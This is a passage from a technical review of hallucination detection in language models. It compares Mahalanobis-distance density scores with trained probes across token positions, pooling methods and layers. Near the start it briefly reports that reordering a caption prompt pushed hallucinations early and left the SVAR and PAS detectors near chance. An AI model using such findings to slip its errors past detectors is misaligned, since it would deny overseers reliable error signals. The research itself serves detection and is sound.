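| PAS | Attention from the word to the earlier caption | 98% |

They also asked the model to describe the smallest and least obvious objects first, which moved many hallucinations to the start of the caption. SVAR and PAS then did little better than chance.

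None of these detectors measures density, but the same test would work for per-token distances. For a claim late in a biography, one would compute the claim's average MD in the original text, with the preceding sentences removed, and with those sentences replaced. If removal lowered the average by 50 and replacement lowered it by 10, position would account for 80% of the drop from removal. The replacement sentences should have the same number of tokens and similar punctuation, because otherwise the edit could change which tokens have massive activations.

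### Do the remedies work?

Searches of the literature found tests on generated text for only some of the possible remedies.

| Remedy | Tests on generated text |
|---|---|
| Background subtraction (RMD) | Per-token and mean-pooled scores |
| Dimension reduction (RDE) | Mean-pooled scores only |
| Covariance shrinkage | None found |
| Separate statistics by position | None found; one test on robot controllers |
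| Separate statistics by token type | None found |

The background subtraction in RMD roughly cancels the score of a kind of token with a very large shift only if that kind is equally common in the reference set and the background. If it has a share $p$ of the reference set and $q$ of the background, a score of about $1/p-1/q$ remains. For example, a kind that makes up one in 1,000 reference tokens but one in 200 background tokens keeps a score of about 800.

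Vazhentsev and colleagues fitted the background to the model's own responses to other prompts, so the two sets should at least have similar punctuation. But SATRMD's mixed results compared with SATMD do not show whether its gains came from removing confounds.

Agnimo and colleagues' mean-pooled RMD raised AUROC on RAGTruth with Llama 2 13B only from 0.23 to 0.25. Their version takes the square root of each distance before subtracting, so effects shared by both distances don't cancel exactly. For example, if a confound adds 6,000 to squared distances of 4,400 and 4,100, their difference stays at 300, but the difference between their square roots falls from 2.3 to 1.5.

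Reducing dimensions by keeping only the directions of greatest variance can preserve the confounds. Suppose one token in 50 has a value of 2,500 in one coordinate, while all other variation has a standard deviation of 0.5 in each of 4,096 coordinates. That coordinate then accounts for 99% of the total variance, so ordinary principal component analysis would keep it first.

RDE uses a nonlinear version of this analysis. It gives little weight to outliers, so harmless rare tokens no longer widen its covariance and can get even larger distances. Its results use mean pooling, so they don't show how it would work for single tokens.

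**Covariance shrinkage.** Shrinkage stabilises a covariance matrix by mixing it with a simpler one:

$$\Sigma_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\,\Sigma+\lambda\,\bar v\,I$$

Here $\bar v$ is the average variance across coordinates, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the shrinkage. Shrinkage makes the matrix invertible even with few reference vectors and keeps MD from magnifying directions whose variance the data underestimate. But massive activations inflate $\bar v$, which is about 30 in the example above even though the ordinary variance is 0.25. With $\lambda=0.1$, shrinkage would raise the effect of a massive activation from about half a standard deviation of MD to nearly eight. A user should therefore remove tokens with massive activations before applying shrinkage.

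**Separate reference statistics.** Subtracting a separate mean for each token position or type removes the average differences between these groups. Sharing one covariance matrix across the groups limits the data and storage needed. Text has no fixed length, unlike the robot plans in *VLA-FAIL*, but one mean per broad band of positions would probably be enough, since Song and Zhong found that the positional part of the hidden state changes smoothly.

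Grouping by token type is harder because rare types have few examples. If a group's mean is estimated from $m$ independent tokens, the error in that mean adds about $d/m$ to the MD of every new token in the group. With $d=4{,}096$, the error adds about 4 for a group of 1,000 tokens and 410 for a group of ten. Giving every rare name its own mean would therefore make rare names look unusual again. Broad groups such as names, numbers, punctuation and function words would avoid this, although an obscure name could still lie far from the average name.

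## What do the comparisons show about where error signals sit?

Trained probes can detect errors from hidden states at many token positions and layers. They usually do best at the tokens that contain the answer, and at layers somewhere between the middle of the network and the last few. It doesn't follow that errors make those states unusual, which is what a density detector needs. Three different claims are easy to confuse here:

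- **Present:** some function of the hidden state predicts errors better than chance.
- **Readable:** a particular probe can learn such a function from the labelled examples available.
- **Unusual:** hidden states behind errors lie farther from the reference mean than those behind correct output.

A probe can detect an error only if the hidden state contains information about it, but that information doesn't have to make the state unusual. A simple probe can also miss errors that do make the state unusual.

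### What a probe can see and MD can miss

Suppose that whitened hidden states have 4,096 dimensions and that an error shifts the state by 3 standard deviations along one direction. The shift adds 9 to MD on average, which is only a tenth of MD's standard deviation of about 90. MD would rank a shifted state above a clean one 53% of the time, an AUROC of 0.53. A probe that measures only the shifted direction excludes variation in the other 4,095, so its score moves by the full 3 standard deviations and its AUROC is 0.98.

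The result is the same if the error changes thousands of coordinates slightly, because in whitened space one can always rotate the axes so that a fixed shift lies along a single axis.

| Size of shift, in standard deviations | AUROC of an ideal linear probe | AUROC of MD, 4,096 dimensions | AUROC of MD, 512 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
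| 10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.98 |

*Calculated for one hidden state, assuming Gaussian states with the same covariance for correct and wrong output.*

A probe can therefore reach an AUROC of 0.86, a good result on many benchmarks, while MD does barely better than chance on the same states.

Averaging over tokens can help MD. If 100 independent tokens all have the same 3-standard-deviation shift, ATMD still rises by 9, but its standard deviation falls to about 9, so the signal grows to about 1 standard deviation, for an AUROC of 0.76. A mean-pooled score refitted to averages would rise by about 10 standard deviations, and the output of a probe on the averaged state would shift by 30. If only one of the 100 tokens has the shift, ATMD rises by 0.01 standard deviations and the probe's output shifts by 0.3. The shift would still be 3 if the same probe were applied to that token alone.

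MD can also detect errors that a linear probe misses. Suppose errors leave the mean unchanged but raise the variance by 5% in every direction. MD then rises by 205, or about 2.3 standard deviations, and reaches an AUROC of about 0.94. A linear probe does no better than chance because the two groups have the same mean along every direction.

Both effects appear in the expected difference in MD between wrong and correct output. If the reference set has the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of correct states, and wrong states have mean $\mu_e$ and covariance $\Sigma_e$, the difference is

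$$(\mu_e-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_e-\mu)+\left[\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma_e)-d\right]$$

The first term is the squared shift that a linear probe can use. The bracket measures extra scatter, and it is negative if wrong states vary less than correct ones. In 4,096 dimensions, even a small change in scatter can outweigh a shift that a probe easily detects. MD may then rank errors well, or backwards, for reasons largely unrelated to what the probe detects.

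### Last tokens, answer tokens and averages

Early probe studies mostly read the last token. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) introduced SAPLMA, a small neural network trained on the hidden state at the final token. They ran OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B on true and false sentences about six topics and tested the network on a topic left out of training. With the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for OPT and 83% for Llama, compared with 50% for guessing. The hidden state at the last token of a short sentence can therefore be used to predict whether the sentence is true, but they tested no other position.

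Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *INSIDE* that their EigenScore method worked better with the last token than with an average over all tokens. EigenScore measures the spread of ten sampled answers with the log determinant of their hidden states' covariance matrix, so it is neither a probe nor a distance from typical states. However, their plot compares a last-token state from layer 17 of Llama 7B with an average from the final layer, so the layer could explain some or all of the gain.

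Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) made a cleaner comparison in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They trained linear probes at several token positions and chose the best layer for each on validation data. They focused particularly on the "exact answer" tokens, which determine whether the answer is right or wrong. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", these are the tokens of "Hartford".

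| Position | Mistral 7B, trivia | Mistral 7B, maths | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Last generated token | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

*AUROC of linear probes on the instruction-tuned versions of both models.*

The error signal was strong just after the question, weakened as the response went on, peaked at the answer, and rose again towards the end. The gain over the last token ranged from 0.02 for Llama on trivia to 0.18 for Mistral on maths.

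Scoring only the exact answer also helped some methods that don't use hidden states. Orgad and colleagues tested the lowest token score, which is computed from the model's output. For Mistral on trivia, its AUROC rose from 0.63 over the whole response to 0.75 over the exact answer. Part of the benefit may come from leaving out words that don't affect correctness, which could help a density detector too. On a test of gender bias in pronoun resolution, though, the same restriction lowered the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.53.

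Exact answer tokens must be located before they can be scored. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), GPT-4o did this with about 97% accuracy, but this adds a call to another model, and a biography has no single answer to locate. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the right position is not known in advance. It also shows that last-token probes can give confident truth labels to words such as "the" and "city" before the sentence has stated anything true or false. A confident probe output at a token therefore does not prove that the token contains an error signal.

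### Signals before the answer

A hidden state can reflect how likely the model is to make a mistake even before it answers. Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions about supplied passages in English, Hindi and Hinglish, a mixture of the two. A linear probe at the last answer token beat one at the last prompt token in all nine combinations of model and language. In English, AUROC was 0.76 to 0.77 before the answer and 0.81 to 0.89 after it.

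Scores for Hindi and Hinglish were higher still, reaching 0.99 in one case, but some are based on very few correct answers. Mistral answered only 17 of the 2,242 Hindi questions correctly.

The ranking of positions can reverse when the probe changes. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) insert a few trainable vectors into the model's input and train them with a linear probe, leaving the model unchanged. They tested Qwen3 models of 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters on trivia, school maths and medical questions. In eight of nine cases, PEP reading the state just before the answer beat an ordinary linear probe reading the second-last token after the answer. When both read the state after the answer, AUROC on trivia with the 8-billion-parameter model was 0.856 for PEP and 0.762 for the linear probe.

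A linear probe's poor score therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks information about an error at that point. But PEP doesn't show that the original hidden state contained that information either, because the inserted vectors change what the model computes. A written prompt can have a similar effect. *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that adding a guiding prompt raised SAPLMA's score on layer 16 of Llama 2 7B Chat from 0.577 to 0.794. A density detector would need the same prompt for the reference set and the tested responses, because the prompt itself shifts the hidden states.

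### When averaging works well

Mean pooling performs much better with probes than most of the density results suggest. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) ran finished RAGTruth responses, together with their sources, through four "observer" models. They averaged each observer's hidden states over the response and trained a logistic regression on these averages. AUROC on the test set was 0.879 to 0.894. Prompting the same observers to judge whether the response contained anything unsupported gave 0.418 to 0.728, though with only one untuned prompt.

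In a separate comparison on 5,000 training responses, the average beat the second-last response token in all 28 combinations of observer and layer. With each at its best layer, the average led by 0.10 to 0.12. An unsupported detail can appear anywhere in a RAGTruth response. The average includes some information from every part of the response, while a token near the end may retain little about an early mistake.

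The probe on the last prompt token had an AUROC of only about 0.52 in this comparison. This is partly expected, because RAGTruth pairs each source with responses from six models, and the prompt contains no information about which of them are faithful. But the type of task can be identified from the prompt, and hallucination rates in the test set range from 18% to 64% between tasks. Knowing only the task would give an AUROC of about 0.73 on that set. The probe may have scored lower because the 5,000 responses had a different mix of tasks, or because it failed to learn the difference between tasks.

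For short questions, the last token can be the better choice. In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on hidden states from the question, the answer or both. On trivia questions with Qwen2.5 7B, the last token beat mean and maximum pooling by 1.1 to 2.3 AUROC points when all three used the same kind of neural network. A small transformer that weighted the tokens itself gained another 0.8 points. These differences are much smaller than the one on RAGTruth, so response length may matter more than any general advantage of one position.

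### Maximum pooling on raw states and learned features

Fujikawa and Sato provide the clearest evidence that the best way to pool tokens depends on whether one pools raw hidden states or learned features. They tested both on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo 12B and Llama 3.3 70B, using four sets of short-answer questions. One version pooled the raw hidden states and then applied a small neural network, while the other computed learned features for each token before pooling.

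On raw states, maximum pooling lost to mean pooling in nine of the twelve settings, winning only on three datasets with Mistral. On learned features, it won in all twelve. For trivia questions with the 70-billion-parameter model, the AUROCs were:

| What was pooled | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Raw hidden states | 0.913 | 0.880 |
| Learned token features | 0.911 | 0.937 |

A raw maximum takes each coordinate from whichever token has the highest value, so the result may resemble no actual token. Suppose again that an error moves one token by 3 standard deviations, with the shift spread evenly over 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates. Each coordinate moves by only $3/\sqrt{4{,}096}\approx0.05$ standard deviations, which hardly affects any maximum. A learned feature can combine the coordinates before the maximum is taken, so that the error shifts a single number by the full 3 standard deviations.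 The highest of 30 ordinary tokens would typically be about 2 standard deviations above the mean, so the error can stand out.

Taking the highest per-token MD differs from both versions. It combines the coordinates before taking the maximum, but without using labels, so the same shift adds only 9 to a distance with a standard deviation of 90. The success of maximum pooling on learned features is therefore little reason to expect maximum MD to work well.

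Fujikawa and Sato also tested longer answers, with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

| Model | Last-token probe | Mean of learned features | Maximum of learned features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.748 | 0.851 | 0.861 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.669 | 0.728 | 0.849 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.720 | 0.742 | 0.788 |

*AUROC on LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long factual answers.*

On long answers, the last token did worst on all three models. On all four short-answer datasets, it narrowly beat mean pooling with the 70-billion-parameter model but lost to it with the two smaller models. The long-answer figures for the two larger models are uncertain because their training data included only 69 and 35 hallucinated responses. In addition, GPT-5 mini labelled the long answers from its own knowledge, without reference answers.

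### The best layer for a probe

In most probe studies, the best layer comes before the final one, but its position varies by study, from less than halfway through the network to almost nine-tenths of the way. In the DRIFT experiments on Qwen2.5 7B, AUROC on questions about named people, places and things peaked at 0.877 near layer 20 of 28.

| Study | Model and data | Best layer | Share of depth |
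|---|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell | Llama 2 7B, written statements | 16 of 32 | 50% |
| Azaria and Mitchell | OPT-6.7B, written statements | 20 of 32 | 63% |
| Azaria and Mitchell | OPT-6.7B, its own statements | 28 of 32 | 88% |
| Fujikawa and Sato | Llama 3.1 8B, short answers | 14 of 32 | 44% |
| Fujikawa and Sato | Llama 3.3 70B, short answers | 36 of 80 | 45% |
| Bhatnagar and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, short answers | 14 of 32 | 44% |
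| Bhatnagar and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, short answers | 20 of 28 | 71% |
| Mrykhin and Malykh | Qwen3 8B, three datasets | 25 of 36 | 69% |
| Mrykhin and Malykh | Qwen3 32B, three datasets | 57 of 64 | 89% |

*The figures from Fujikawa and Sato are medians over methods and datasets. Those from Mrykhin and Malykh are medians over datasets, for states read after the answer.*

Bhatnagar and colleagues suggest that the last layers discard information about confidence because it isn't needed to predict the next token. Alternatively, the information might still be there but be harder for probes to read, if the extra next-token variance that may weaken MD at the final layer also affects them.

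The Grounding Probes experiments suggest that much of the error signal is still present at the last layer. Scoring the last layer instead of the selected one lowered AUROC by 0.05 to 0.08, to between 0.67 and 0.74. Rathmayr and colleagues searched only the upper half of each network. For Llama 3.1 8B, the selected layer was the earliest one they tried, so an earlier layer might have worked better.

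EigenScore also worked best near the middle layers and did clearly worse in the early layers and the last one. But it measures how much several answers differ, so it could peak where the model represents meaning well rather than truth. Token-level classifiers in *Truth-Aware Context Selection* (2024) were most accurate at layers 11 to 16 on TruthfulQA, which fits the idea of a middle-layer truth signal more directly.

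The Hinglish study found a very different curve. AUROC rose sharply and levelled off within the first few layers, and the best layers for probes trained in one language and tested on Hinglish ranged from 2 to 27. The labels may partly explain the difference. Singh counted an answer as hallucinated if its word overlap with the reference answer had an F1 below 0.5. If the reference is "Warsaw", the correct answer "She was born in Warsaw" has an F1 of only 0.33 and counts as a hallucination. A probe could therefore do well by recognising long answers, and an early layer might be enough for that.

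### Do errors sit in middle layers at particular tokens?

The density results seem to suggest that error signals are concentrated at individual tokens and in the middle layers. ATMD mostly beat mean-pooled MD, and it usually did best in the middle layers. The conclusion would follow if per-token scores did better because errors are local, and if the layer where MD works best is the one with the most information about errors. But the reference set, the number of dimensions and the dataset could each explain the results instead.

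Part of the advantage of the per-token scores that Vazhentsev and colleagues tested may come from a reference set of correct responses. Even if it doesn't, ATMD's success wouldn't show where the error is, because a shift at one token can raise the score as much as smaller shifts at many tokens.

The RAGTruth results show that an averaged hidden state can contain plenty of information about errors. On Llama 2 13B's responses, a mean-pooled probe from Rathmayr and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.916, while Agnimo and colleagues found 0.23 for mean-pooled MD. The probe did have two large advantages, because it used a different model to read the text and was trained on 15,090 labelled responses.

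MD's AUROC is far enough below 0.5 to show that its scores contained information about errors, but ranked responses in reverse. Response length may explain much of this result, but it explains much less of the probe's success. Comparing only responses of similar length lowered the probe's pooled AUROC from 0.894 to 0.881.

**Dimension.** A detector may do poorly at a position or layer only because it has too many dimensions for its data. Rathmayr and colleagues' probe on all 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B had a test AUROC of 0.786. Keeping only 512 principal components, with the same tokens, layer and labels, raised it to 0.888. Without this reduction, training AUROC was as high as 0.9995 across the four observers, which suggests that the probes had largely memorised their training data. Tuning the penalty on large weights worked slightly better than reducing the dimensions, so the full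 states also contained the information.

Reducing dimensions would help MD much less. An AUROC of 0.888 corresponds to a shift of about 1.7 standard deviations, which adds only about 3 to MD. In 512 dimensions, MD has a standard deviation of 32, so its AUROC would be about 0.53. With five dimensions it could reach about 0.7, but only if those five contained the shift. An unsupervised method has no labels to help find it. This may be one reason RDE did no better than MD in earlier tests, even though it uses fewer dimensions.

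The best layer can change with the text, even with the same model and token position. In Azaria and Mitchell's tests of OPT-6.7B, layer 20 worked best on the written statements. On 245 statements that OPT generated itself, layer 28 had an AUROC of 0.761, compared with 0.718 for layer 20 and 0.661 for the middle layer. They had no explanation for the change. It may have happened because the written sentences followed fixed patterns, while the generated ones were more varied.

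Probes often fail when the task changes, which makes it even less likely that error signals sit in a single place. When Mrykhin and Malykh trained a linear probe on two of their datasets and tested it on the third, AUROC was only 0.51 to 0.57. Orgad and colleagues found that probes transferred between tasks that require similar skills, such as recalling facts, but not reliably between other tasks. The DRIFT detectors transferred better, and most AUROCs were between 0.75 and 0.93 when they used answer tokens, but all four datasets were question answering. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), which tests probes on altered versions of true and false statements, argues that representations of truth rely on superficial resemblance.

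Mixing tasks can also make a signal look stronger than it is. The best Grounding Probe had an AUROC of 0.894 on the pooled RAGTruth data but 0.859 when averaged over the three tasks, because recognising a task with many hallucinations raises the pooled score.

The part of the inference about layers has better support than the part about tokens. Probes and per-token distances both tend to work better before the final layer, at 44% to 89% of the network's depth, though that range is too wide to call "middle". The best evidence about individual tokens comes from probes on exact answers. Trained classifiers can detect errors well from those tokens, but this doesn't show that the tokens lie far from a reference mean.

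One could test this directly by using the same labelled hidden states to compute the two terms in the formula for the expected difference in MD at each position and layer. A linear probe's AUROC helps estimate only the first term, the squared shift between correct and wrong states. The second term, the difference in scatter, could be largest at another token or layer, in which case the position and layer that suit a probe best would be the wrong choice for MD.
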